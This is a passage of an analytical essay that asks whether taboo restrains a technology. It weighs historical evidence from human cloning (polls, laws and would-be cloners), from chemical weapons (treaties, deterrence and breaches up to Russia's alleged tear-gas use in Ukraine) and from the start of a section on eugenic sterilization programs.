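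Leading cloning scientists also objected, including Ian Wilmut, who had led the work on Dolly. In 2001 two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, announced that they would clone babies. Jaenisch and Wilmut (2001) replied in *Don't Clone Humans!* that they would never favor copying a person, for many social and ethical reasons, but that their immediate concern was the harm they had seen in cloned animals. Like Clinton's remark about Seed, their reply combines a moral objection with a judgment about risk.

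First Things' *Of course reproductive cloning is on the biotech agenda* (2007) quotes a *Nature* article that described human reproductive cloning as "universally deemed as unacceptable." The same article recalled that in 1994 the *Washington Post* had called even the creation of embryos for research "unconscionable." By 2007 the objection to cloned babies had hardly weakened, though people were still arguing about research embryos.

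Even so, the United States never passed a federal ban. *Cloning Policy in the United States*, part of a report by The New Atlantis, a journal that opposes human cloning, attributes this to disagreement over whether to ban research cloning too. Hardly any legislator wanted cloned babies, but most Republicans wanted to outlaw cloning embryos for any purpose, while most Democrats wanted to outlaw only births and allow research. Opponents called the Democrats' approach "clone-and-kill" because researchers would have to freeze or destroy every embryo they made. The House of Representatives passed a complete ban in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. A ban on births alone failed in the House in 2007, by 204 votes to 213.

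The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly filled the gap. In a 1998 letter to the boards that review research on human subjects, it asserted that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, and that it would refuse for safety reasons. As of 2015, seven states banned all human cloning and ten banned only cloning to produce a baby. More than half had no law on the subject, including Oregon, where Mitalipov's team cloned human embryos.

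More than thirty countries had banned every form of human cloning by 2005, so Miller is right that such bans were fairly easy to get, at least outside the United States. But the same dispute over research divided the United Nations. The General Assembly's declaration on human cloning, which The New Atlantis' *Cloning Then and Now* dates to March 8, 2005, called on members to prohibit all forms of human cloning that were incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Eighty-four countries supported it, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Mexico. Britain, India and South Korea were among those that voted against it. Britain had explicitly permitted therapeutic cloning in 2001, and India's guidelines encouraged research on early embryos, so their votes did not mean that they supported cloning babies.

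### What Americans think of it

Gallup has asked Americans in most years since 2001 whether cloning humans is morally acceptable or morally wrong. The table gives the percentages for every year in the series, which has no figure for 2024.

| Year | Acceptable | Wrong | Year | Acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7 | 88 | 2014 | 13 | 83 |
| 2002 | 7 | 90 | 2015 | 15 | 81 |
| 2003 | 8 | 90 | 2016 | 13 | 81 |
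| 2004 | 9 | 88 | 2017 | 14 | 83 |
| 2005 | 9 | 87 | 2018 | 16 | 81 |
| 2006 | 8 | 88 | 2019 | 12 | 85 |
| 2007 | 11 | 86 | 2020 | 12 | 85 |
| 2008 | 11 | 85 | 2021 | 13 | 86 |
| 2009 | 9 | 88 | 2022 | 11 | 85 |
| 2010 | 9 | 88 | 2023 | 12 | 84 |
| 2011 | 12 | 84 | 2025 | 8 | 87 |
| 2012 | 10 | 86 | 2026 | 9 | 86 |
| 2013 | 13 | 83 | | | |

Acceptance of human cloning rose from 7% to a high of 16% in May 2018, four months after news of the cloned monkeys, and has since fallen to 9%. Some of this movement is probably sampling noise. The share calling human cloning wrong never fell below 81%. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that in 2026, only extramarital affairs had lower acceptance among 20 behaviors, and that acceptance of human cloning was similarly low among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Acceptance of abortion, by contrast, was 55 percentage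 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

People seem to object more to the birth of a cloned person than to the technique of cloning. When Gallup asked about particular purposes, 59% favored cloning human organs for transplants, 51% favored cloning adult cells for medical research, 34% favored cloning embryos for research, and only 8% favored cloning designed to produce a human being.

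These polls can't show how much of the opposition comes from taboo. Gallup's question doesn't specify whether the cloning would be safe, so someone who calls it wrong may be thinking of the miscarriages. Majority opposition also doesn't prevent cloning by itself. Nine percent of American adults is more than 20 million people, and producing a cloned baby would require only one determined customer and a competent laboratory.

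### People who promised a clone

Several people defied public opinion. Richard Seed attracted a lot of attention but then apparently did nothing. Antinori and Zavos claimed to have started pregnancies but never announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believe that aliens created humanity, founded a company called Clonaid about three months after the news of Dolly. They ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the FDA stopped them, according to Greely, and then moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It allowed no independent tests, supposedly to protect the families' privacy. Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* reports that most people regard Eve as a hoax. A week after the announcement, 86% of Americans told Gallup that cloning intended to result in a birth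 should be illegal.

Human cloning also had at least one possible customer. Karpf describes a 2001 WIRED article about a rich, grieving father who wanted his son back and was ready to ignore the ethical objections. Some prominent people in technology did not share the taboo either. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued in 1997 that fear of clones was a form of racism and that the law should not try to stop rich egotists from copying themselves.

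None of these people could have produced a child, because even the best laboratories did not yet know how to make a cloned human embryo survive. Their failure is therefore not evidence that the taboo worked. If anything, their announcements show that stigma did not silence everyone, and that a notorious idea can attract people who enjoy attention.

### Greely's puzzle

In 2020, Greely was surprised that people had stopped announcing plans to clone a human. Many had promised a clone when it was impossible, but once scientists had cloned human embryos and monkeys, he could find nobody who intended to try. The laws had changed little since the early 2000s, and many countries had never banned human cloning. There were still grieving parents and ambitious young scientists, and there were more egocentric billionaires than before, some openly pursuing immortality. Greely called this a real mystery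 and invited readers to explain it.

Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told Weintraub, "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it." Anyone who wants a child who resembles them can have one through ordinary reproduction. A widow who cloned her husband would have a baby to raise rather than the adult she lost. A clone of a dead child would be a different person, shaped by a different pregnancy and upbringing, and Lovell-Badge thinks the child's family would suffer more as a result.

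This explains why sensible people don't want a clone, but people often want things for bad reasons. Companies already sell cloned dogs to owners who presumably miss the old dog, even though the puppy is a different animal. Greely doubts that the public has absorbed what experts say about clones, but he notes that the markets for cloned pets and livestock are not huge. If few people buy a cloned pet, which is legal and fairly respectable, even fewer would probably pay for a cloned child, since producing one would require a dozen surrogates and some fetuses would die.

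The danger of cloning is also a strong rival explanation. Lovell-Badge points out that clones sometimes die just after birth and that only a small proportion live long and happily. A doctor who caused that in human infants would face lawsuits, and perhaps prison, whatever people thought of cloning. Still, danger did not deter He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos, and who went to prison for it. Greely suspects that the prison sentence frightened some would-be imitators, and that embryo editing had become a more exciting way to shock the world than cloning.

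Better substitutes removed another reason to clone. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells, and a year later he and James Thomson did the same with human cells. These cells carry the patient's own DNA, as cloned ones would, but making them requires no eggs or embryos. Kevin Eggan of Harvard told Weintraub that his second-year undergraduates can make them. Researchers therefore had less reason to improve human nuclear transfer for medical purposes, which left less work for a future cloner to build on.

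A hypothetical calculation shows how these explanations combine. Suppose 100,000 people would like a clone and one in 1,000 of them could pay for the project, which leaves 100. If one in 20 of those would accept the likely deaths, five remain, and a taboo that deters 80% of them leaves one. In that case, weak demand and danger account for most of the restraint, though the taboo still prevents four attempts. If a safer method led half of the 100 to accept the risk, the same taboo would leave ten people ready to try. Because the real technique is still dangerous, nobody knows how well the taboo would work if cloning became safe.

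Even these explanations don't fully account for the lack of new announcements. Seed and Clonaid needed no working method to make theirs, so danger should not have stopped others from doing the same. Fear of ridicule may have stopped them. After Hwang's fraud and Clonaid's unverified claim of 14 cloned children, anyone who promised a clone looked like a crank, and reporters were used to such promises. That is a kind of stigma, but it attaches to making foolish claims and would disappear if someone produced a healthy cloned child.

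The taboo is most plausible as an explanation for the behavior of the few people with the necessary skill. Mitalipov's team had cloned human embryos in a state with no law on cloning, and made no effort to transfer one to a woman. Prominent cloning scientists told Weintraub that they had never intended to copy a person and were as wary of the idea as everyone else. They may have internalized the taboo so fully that they were never tempted, or they may simply have seen no point in cloning a child, in which case there was nothing for the taboo to restrain. An outside observer cannot tell which explanation is right from the scientists' behavior alone.

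### Why IVF escaped the same stigma

In vitro fertilization (IVF) is a useful comparison because people once condemned it in similar terms. In IVF, doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to a uterus. In the early 1970s critics called this unnatural and warned that it would produce damaged children. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing the method, so they relied on private money. Their attempts failed for years before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born healthy in July 1978. Clinics soon opened in many countries, and Edwards won a Nobel Prize in 2010.

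Stigma cost IVF some funding but did not stop two determined men whose patients badly wanted children. Some disapproval remains. Gallup finds that Americans widely accept IVF but are divided over destroying the frozen embryos left over from it, which 49% call acceptable and 43% call wrong. Since the mid-1990s, Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos.

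Gallup's figures on cloned animals make it doubtful that a healthy baby was enough by itself to win acceptance for IVF, or that the first healthy clone would win people over to human cloning. Americans have had healthy cloned livestock for a quarter of a century, and cloned pets more recently, yet acceptance of animal cloning was 31% in 2001 and 27% in 2026, the lowest in the series. Few people have any use for a cloned animal, whereas many have an infertile friend or relative, and a healthy IVF baby showed them what that person stood to gain.

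A technique closer to cloning fits the same pattern. Some women carry a disease in their mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy and have a little DNA of their own. Doctors can move the nucleus of such a woman's egg into a healthy donor's egg whose nucleus has been removed, then fertilize it, so that the child has DNA from three people. A boy conceived by a technique of this kind was born in Mexico in 2016. The work on the egg resembles cloning, and the phrase "three-parent baby" alarmed many people, but doctors went ahead because a family had a medical reason to want it. This is only partial evidence about the taboo on cloning, since the child is not a genetic copy of anyone and the method does not require resetting an adult cell.

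IVF also reduced the demand for cloning. It often lets an infertile couple have a child related to both of them, whereas a clone would be the genetic copy of only one parent. Donated eggs or sperm help many of the couples for whom this isn't possible. The case for cloning is strongest for people who produce no eggs or sperm and don't want a donor. Mitalipov hopes to help women without eggs by using their skin or blood cells to make egg-like cells that a partner's sperm could fertilize. If that works, even fewer people will have a reason to choose cloning.

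### Plans that people hide or disown

Greely looked for public announcements, but at least one proposal was made privately. In July 2018 Bryan Bishop, a Bitcoin developer, sent the financier Jeffrey Epstein a plan for a company that would produce the first "designer baby" within five years, "and possibly a human clone." Epstein Exposed's *Bryan Bishop* quotes the emails, which the US Justice Department released. Epstein replied that he was willing to invest, but wrote, "The problem is only if I am seen to lead." Bishop has said he never took money from Epstein. The reply suggests that stigma deterred public involvement more than investment. But Epstein was already a convicted sex offender and had other reasons to avoid publicity, and the plan was mainly about editing embryos.

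In March 2026, R3 Bio, a startup in Richmond, California, told Wired that it had raised money to develop monkey "organ sacks", bodies with the usual organs but no brain, as an alternative to animal testing. About a week later, MIT Technology Review reported that its founder, John Schloendorn, had privately pitched brainless human clones that could serve as spare bodies for the old or sick. The evidence summarized by Silicon Canals includes a 2023 letter to stakeholders, signed by Schloendorn, that discussed "body replacement cloning", and a session he gave in Boston in September 2025 titled "Full Body Replacement."

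R3 denied it, stating that Schloendorn "never made any statement regarding hypothetical 'non-sentient human clones'" carried by surrogates, and that allegations of any intent to create human clones were "categorically false." However, Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* quotes cofounder Alice Gilman as saying that the team "reserves the right to hold hypothetical futuristic discussions" on the subject. R3 later stated on its website that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* points out that this does not address whether the reporting was accurate. MIT Technology Review found no evidence that R3 had cloned any animal larger than a rodent, and nothing suggests that its investors support human cloning.

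If the reporting is right, the taboo led people to keep the idea quiet but not to give it up, and they could still raise money for a less shocking product. Even if the denial is right, the company thought the association with human cloning harmful enough to reject in the strongest terms. But startups often work in secret for commercial reasons, and almost any company would deny planning to create humans without working brains, an idea whose horror may have mattered more than the cloning. José Cibelli, who was among the first scientists to try to clone human embryos, spoke of a "yuck factor", but he also listed practical obstacles, such as the lack of artificial wombs, which means someone would have to persuade a woman to carry an abnormal fetus.

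In July 2026 the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson boasted of having "cloned" himself as a newborn. Landymore (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*, explains that Johnson had only had some of his adult cells turned into stem cells, which is routine in laboratories. Johnson illustrated his post with a picture of himself edited to look like a baby, and acknowledged that the idea might scare some people. He was happy to use the word "cloned" for publicity, but according to The Express Tribune's *Bryan Johnson claims he has 'cloned' himself using stem cells* (2026), he later clarified that "baby Bryan" was not a human clone.

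## Historical evidence: chemical weapons

Armies used chemical weapons on a huge scale in the First World War and only occasionally afterward, and almost every government now condemns them. They are a better test of a taboo than human cloning, because it is clear that they worked and that some armies wanted them. But for most of the twentieth century the taboo covered only their use. Governments that condemned chemical weapons kept making them, and still had more than 70,000 tonnes in the 1990s.

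### A century of treaties

The historian Christopher Capozzola told MIT News (2013) that the taboo against chemical weapons goes back to ancient times, when people considered poison a treacherous and dishonorable way to fight. The first international ban on gas came in 1899, when governments at a peace conference in The Hague promised not to use projectiles designed to spread it. The declaration covered the weapon's use but not the weapon itself, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*.

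On April 22, 1915, German soldiers near Ypres, in Belgium, opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the enemy's trenches. The 1899 Hague Declaration banned only projectiles that spread gas, so using cylinders got around its wording. Britain and France soon used gas too. By the end of the war the two sides had used more than 100,000 tonnes, which killed about 90,000 people and injured about a million.

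The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their production. Most of the governments that joined reserved the right to ignore it if an enemy broke it, so in practice they had only promised not to use gas first. During the Second World War the main powers made more gas than armies had used in the First, and they kept some of it near the front. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari, and the mustard gas it was secretly carrying poisoned hundreds of people. Yet neither side used gas as a weapon in the major battles in Europe.

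The United States and the Soviet Union built up large stockpiles of chemical weapons during the Cold War. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993, banned developing, making and keeping them everywhere. It took effect in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that members comply. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in 2017. The United States had nearly 28,000 tonnes and destroyed the last of them on July 7, 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline.

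| Agreement | Did it ban using gas? | Did it ban making and storing gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration, 1899 | Yes, in projectiles, in wars between members | No |
| Washington Treaty, 1922 (never took effect) | Yes | No |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Yes, though most members reserved a right to retaliate | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes, including tear gas as a method of warfare | Yes, and members had to destroy what they had |

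The first ban on using gas and the first worldwide ban on making it were thus 94 years apart.

### Why people singled out gas

Bullets, shells and firebombs also kill people horribly, but armies use them without much embarrassment. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, the political scientist Richard Price (1995) tries to explain why chemical weapons are treated differently, using a method he takes from Nietzsche and Foucault. In a genealogy, the researcher traces a moral rule to its origins without assuming that people adopted it for a good reason, and pays attention to accidents and to who gained power from the rule.

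Much of the history looks accidental. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *Norms and Deterrence*, point out that asphyxiating shells did not yet exist when the declaration of 1899 banned them, and that delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't think it mattered. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an absolute ban anyway. He would have settled for less if anyone had strongly objected, but the delegates thought they were only repeating an old rule that wouldn't stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The resulting treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to either the clause or the protocol without the 1899 declaration.

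The gas lobby also unintentionally helped turn the public against gas. In the United States and Britain, chemical companies wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what the weapon could do. In 1921 the *New York Times* reported, based on information from the US Chemical Warfare Service, that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Opponents of gas said much the same, so for years hardly anyone contradicted the stories, and the public began to demand a ban. By 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society was complaining that the feeling against gas came from hysteria and propaganda.

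Not all soldiers who had experienced gas found it uniquely horrible. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, notes that the soldiers in *All Quiet on the Western Front* fear tanks more. The military strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, whom the Germans had gassed, later recommended gas as more humane than ordinary weapons. The American Legion, a veterans' organization, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare" in 1926. This complicates Geoffrey Miller's claim that bans came easily because mustard gas had already horrified the public. The first ban came before the public horror, some of which lobbyists later produced. Miller's account, in which horror precedes the ban, fits poison better, since the delegates at The Hague banned poison in war without any real debate.

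But an early ban wasn't enough to create a taboo. The 1899 conference also imposed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, when bombing from the air hardly existed. Within two decades, armies were bombing cities from airships and airplanes. Price's account therefore also depends on the later accidents. A skeptic could reply that governments kept the ban on gas because they found bombs more useful.

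Price also connects the taboo with the idea of civilization. The Hague declaration protected only the countries that joined it, and joining such agreements was one way for a country to count as civilized. European governments therefore found it harder to use gas on one another than on people they looked down on. Senator David Reed objected to the Geneva Protocol because it would stop Americans from gassing "the next savage race with which we find ourselves in war." He thought gas would be kinder to them than bayonets and shrapnel. The United States did not join the protocol until 1975.

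Once armies had gone without gas for a while, the lack of attacks strengthened the taboo. People got used to the bombing of cities, but few civilians ever experienced gas, so it stayed as frightening as a new weapon. At a 1990 US Senate hearing about Iraq, someone argued that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler hadn't used them, though nobody in the room knew why he hadn't. The reason was probably not moral, since Hitler murdered people with gas in extermination camps, but his restraint on the battlefield still became an argument for the taboo.

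### Fear of retaliation and other explanations

Deterrence is the main rival explanation. An army that fears a gas attack on its own soldiers or cities has good reason not to start one. Price and Tannenwald accept that deterrence mattered but argue that it can't explain enough. It doesn't fit wars in which the other side had no gas, such as the Spanish Civil War, Korea and Vietnam. They also ask why leaders should have feared gas more than other forms of retaliation. In the Second World War, both sides bombed cities and sank civilian ships despite knowing that the enemy would do the same. In their view, gas could deter because people already saw it as a separate kind of weapon, so everyone would notice its first use and regard it as crossing a line.

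That is a good argument about why the line was where it was, but it does not show that morality kept anyone from crossing it. Price himself thinks fear of retaliation largely restrained Hitler. That fear was partly mistaken. In 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents like Germany's, but they did not.

The war against Japan is Price and Tannenwald's best example. Many Americans were dying in attacks on Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels on Pacific islands, and Brigadier General Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons" against those soldiers. Price and Tannenwald see no threat of Japanese retaliation, but until May 1945 an American gas attack in the Pacific might have led Japan's ally Germany to gas Britain. Deterrence was clearly absent only for the last three months of the war. President Roosevelt, who detested gas, had died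 in April. Soon after Germany surrendered, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested using gas to save American lives. Tetlock's work on tragic trade-offs suggests that people are more willing to break a taboo to save lives than for money. The war ended before anyone had to decide whether to use gas. Moral objections probably explain some of the restraint in the Pacific, but much of it seems to have come from Roosevelt.

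Some of the other cases have weakened. Price and Tannenwald include France's war in Algeria, but the historian Christophe Lafaye has since documented that French units used toxic gas against fighters hiding in caves there. In Vietnam, the United States used tear gas and defoliants on a large scale while denying they were chemical weapons. Spain is a stronger case. In 1936 the insurgents said they had gas but refused to break international law by using it, and Britain sent diplomats to warn of grave consequences if anyone did.

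**Limited military value.** Gas depends on the wind, burdens supply lines and works badly against soldiers with masks. Price and Tannenwald reply that officers never agreed that it was useless, and that armies usually improve a new weapon until it becomes useful. The taboo may have kept them from doing this with gas. Still, the pattern of use after 1918 fits the military explanation quite well, because the victims were mostly people without masks or gas of their own, such as Ethiopians, Chinese soldiers and Kurdish villagers. Outsiders often considered these same people uncivilized, so it is hard to tell whether attackers chose them out of contempt or because they were defenseless against gas. Iraq's behavior suggests the second motive. It gassed Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s but held back against the United States in 1991, although American officers had expected chemical attacks from the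 first hour.

In 1939 no major army was prepared to make gas a normal part of its operations. Price and Tannenwald attribute this to the taboo, arguing that moral and legal opposition had discouraged armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon. Some evidence from Germany supports this, since international law was one reason that chemical weapons received low priority there. But Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, emphasizes military culture. Officers trained for a different kind of war might have neglected gas even if nobody had objected to it.

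**Substitution by nuclear weapons.** Countries with nuclear weapons may have less need for gas. Horowitz and Narang test this in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* with data on which countries pursued and possessed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Countries that pursued one kind tended to pursue the others too, but those that acquired nuclear weapons became less interested in chemical and biological ones, and sometimes gave them up. India fits this pattern, since it declared its chemical stockpile in 1997 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Critics argue that the data count suspected programs as real ones, which could distort both results. Substitution also can't explain restraint before 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept huge stocks of gas for more than forty years after they had the bomb. It better explains why they finally agreed to destroy those stocks.

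Some Arab governments refused to give up chemical weapons while Israel kept its suspected nuclear arsenal. Price and Tannenwald point out that these governments defended possessing the weapons as a deterrent but did not claim that using them would be acceptable.

### Breaches of the taboo

Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Some people expected gas to be routine in the next war, but others thought a colonial war was weak evidence of how Europeans would fight each other. Japan used gas in China soon afterward, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s.

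Iraq used chemical weapons throughout much of its war with Iran in the 1980s. The toxicologist Alastair Hay estimates in *Has the Use of Chemical Weapons Become A New Norm* (Young, 2018) that Iraqi attacks on the Kurds in 1988 killed about 8,000 people. Other governments did little about Iraq's chemical attacks, and the Reagan administration played them down.

In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. After the United States threatened to strike, Syria's government joined the Convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. But it hid part of its stockpile and continued to use gas, including in an attack on Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017 that may have killed over 100 people. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government began to cooperate with inspectors. *OPCW restores Syria's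 rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026) reports that the OPCW's Executive Council restored the country's rights by consensus in July 2026. *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the organization's teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared. Undeclared stockpiles therefore still existed after the last declared ones were destroyed in 2023.

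The latest findings concern Ukraine, where the OPCW has confirmed several times that samples from the front contained CS, a kind of tear gas. Police may use it, but OPCW (2025) notes that the Convention prohibits it as a method of warfare. At first the inspectors did not name a culprit. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the organization as explaining that its mandate was only to establish whether the grenades had been found along the front.

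In November 2026 Ukraine, with the OPCW's help, completed an investigation into a tear-gas grenade dropped on its soldiers in September 2024. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes it as the first to link the gas to the Russian military. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, including 3,000 in which soldiers needed medical care. Western intelligence agencies believe that Russian troops use the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Russia denies using banned weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them. Its envoy claimed that the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel,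 according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking gas from the First World War, and the Kremlin denies this.

### Whether denial strengthens the taboo

Governments have changed how they explain themselves.

| Government | Where | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Western Front, 1915 | Gas is no crueler than guns and howitzers |
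| Italy | Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Ethiopia does not deserve to count as a civilized nation |
| United States | Vietnam | Tear gas and defoliants are not chemical weapons |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980s | Denial until the last year of the war, then a claim of self-defense |
| Syria | Civil war, from 2013 | Denial |
| Russia | Ukraine, from 2022 | Denial, and accusations against Ukraine |

Germany openly defended gas, but by the 1980s even Iraq, which used it, claimed to support the general ban. When its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended the use of gas in 1988, he told Europeans, "You are living on a civilized continent." In a post for the blog The Duck of Minerva, Price argues that breaking a norm doesn't necessarily weaken it, because the effect depends on how violators justify themselves and how others respond. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, and the outcry was much greater than it had been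 over Iraq, so he concluded in 2013 that the attack was strengthening the taboo. He also didn't see many other governments waiting to follow Syria's example.

Natasha Lander of the RAND Corporation gave Young the opposite view in 2018. She argued that if nobody holds the attackers responsible, other governments will come to treat chemical weapons as tacitly accepted. Alex Simon, who directed a Syria program at the research group Synaps, thought the taboo still had some force because it had just led the United States, Britain and France to bomb Syria, which little else about the war would have led them to do. But he noted that Russia, a major power, was now making excuses for the attacks.

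Denial is weaker evidence than Price suggests. It shows that a government expects admitting the truth to harm it, but denying an attack is very easy and does not stop the next one. In October 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* put Ukraine's count of breaches at over 10,000. Thirteen months later the count was over 14,000, and Russia had denied the breaches throughout. Some people on the Russian side also seem unashamed. A Kremlin-backed news channel reported the use of tear gas grenades in 2023, and Ukrainian investigators found a video of the 2024 attack on a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

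The spread of the weapon is a better measure, and by that measure Price's prediction has only partly held up. No government has repeated an attack on the scale of Ghouta. But the Islamic State used chemical weapons, assassins killed Kim Jong-nam with a nerve agent in 2017, and in 2025 the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in its civil war, which Sudan denied. That October, the OPCW's Director-General expressed great concern at the growing number of allegations around the world (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025).

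The erosion is clearest for milder agents. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* argues that a taboo can become vulnerable when people take it for granted, because they stop discussing why the weapons are wrong and avoid awkward cases that might confuse the rule. Its main example is drugs meant to incapacitate people. Russian forces used one to end a theater siege in Moscow in 2002, killing at least 125 hostages. Tear gas in Ukraine is another awkward case, because most people associate it with the police and few find it as repellent as sarin. Still, the United States openly used tear gas in Vietnam and argued about definitions, whereas Russia denies using it. Price could fairly count that denial as progress, though Russia also has a legal reason for it, since the Convention now settles the definition.

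### Whether stigma reached the builders

Fritz Haber's case suggests that the early taboo on chemical weapons did not extend to building them. Haber, a German chemist, organized his country's gas program and went to Ypres to supervise the first attack. In November 1919 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded him the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, not for his work on gas but for his method of making ammonia, which farmers needed for fertilizer and armies for explosives. Scientists in France and other Allied countries protested against rewarding the man who had started gas warfare.

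The critics' disgust at gas is hard to separate from their hostility to Germany. Allied academies were already excluding German scientists in every field from international organizations, and kept doing so for years. Yet Victor Grignard, a French Nobel laureate, and William Pope, a Cambridge professor, kept their reputations after working on chemical weapons for their governments. The critics may have thought it worse to use gas first than to use it in retaliation, but that would again be a judgment about using gas rather than developing it.

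The protests did little damage to Haber's career. He kept his Nobel Prize and ran his institute in Berlin until 1933, when he resigned because the Nazis ordered him to dismiss his Jewish staff. Pope then invited him to Cambridge, where the physicist Ernest Rutherford is said to have refused to shake his hand. Haber's younger colleagues did even better. James Franck, Gustav Hertz and Otto Hahn all served in his gas unit and later won Nobel Prizes. In the United States, James Conant, who had worked on gas for the Army, became president of Harvard. When the chemist Hermann Staudinger publicly criticized gas warfare, Haber accused him of harming Germany.

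None of the chokepoints that Miller describes closed in those years. Talented chemists joined the programs, governments paid for them, and the chemical industry lobbied to keep them going. This was partly because many of those involved believed they were defending their country, and partly because the treaties allowed them to build the weapons. A chemist could therefore sincerely support the Geneva Protocol while spending his career preparing in case an enemy broke it.

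Stigma did eventually affect suppliers. In the late 1980s, newspapers exposed Western companies that had helped Iraq and Libya make chemical weapons, and a West German executive went to prison for his part in the Libyan project. In 1990, the US Army tried to buy an ingredient for new nerve gas shells. Two American manufacturers, Mobay and Occidental, refused to sell it, citing company policies against supplying chemical weapons programs, although no treaty yet prohibited the sale. But the order was small compared with the rest of their business, and the government had legal powers to compel them. Their refusal wasn't tested further because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that June to stop making chemical weapons.

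## Historical evidence: eugenic programs

Eugenics was a movement to improve human heredity by influencing who had children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and by the 1930s governments in North America and Europe were sterilizing people in its name. Human cloning never had many defenders, but eugenics was once a respectable cause with university chairs, journals and laws, so it is the closest precedent for the disgrace that Geoffrey Miller imagines for AI researchers. The precedent is imperfect, though, because governments kept sterilizing people for decades after many scientists had turned against the movement, and some of its aims survive under other names.

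### A respectable cause

A century ago, most educated people thought of eugenics much as people now think of genetics, according to History News Network's *Eugenic Madness Before We Even Had a Word for Eugenics*. Galton left money for a chair of eugenics at University College London, and the statistician Karl Pearson took the chair in 1911. In the United States, the Eugenics Record Office opened in 1910 at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, and collected family histories, funded by a railroad fortune and later by the Carnegie Institution. In *A State Society for Eugenics* (1913), Texas doctors boasted that a new society in Washington had the support of President Wilson's wife "and others of the elite." That July, the Texas State Society of Social Hygiene added "and Eugenics" to its name.

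*Expertise and the “new science” of eugenics* follows the movement through medical journals from 1907 to 1927, as doctors came to treat bad heredity as a medical emergency rather than the concern of a fringe reform movement. Paul (2016) points out in *Reflections on the Historiography of American Eugenics* that supporters included feminists and misogynists, radicals and conservatives. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) find in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* that some early geneticists avidly supported the movement, while others opposed it or stayed out of it.

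Positive eugenics encouraged supposedly superior people to have more children, for example through "Fitter Families" contests at American fairs. Negative eugenics tried to stop people considered inferior from having any, through marriage bans, confinement and sterilization.

### The sterilization programs

Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907, and by 1927 twenty-six states had passed one. That year the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell*. Most of the laws covered people doctors had labelled feeble-minded, insane or epileptic, and doctors used these labels loosely. Carrie Buck, the young woman in the case, had done ordinary work at school. Her daughter, whom a social worker had judged abnormal as a baby, later made the honor roll.

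The totals below are approximate, and countries counted differently.

| Country | Main law | Sterilizations | End of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 onward, state by state | 60,000–70,000 | State by state, often in the 1970s |
| Germany | 1933 | 400,000 | 1945 |
| Sweden | 1934 | 63,000, many at the patient's request | 1975 |
| Japan | 1948 | 25,000, including 16,500 without consent | 1996 |

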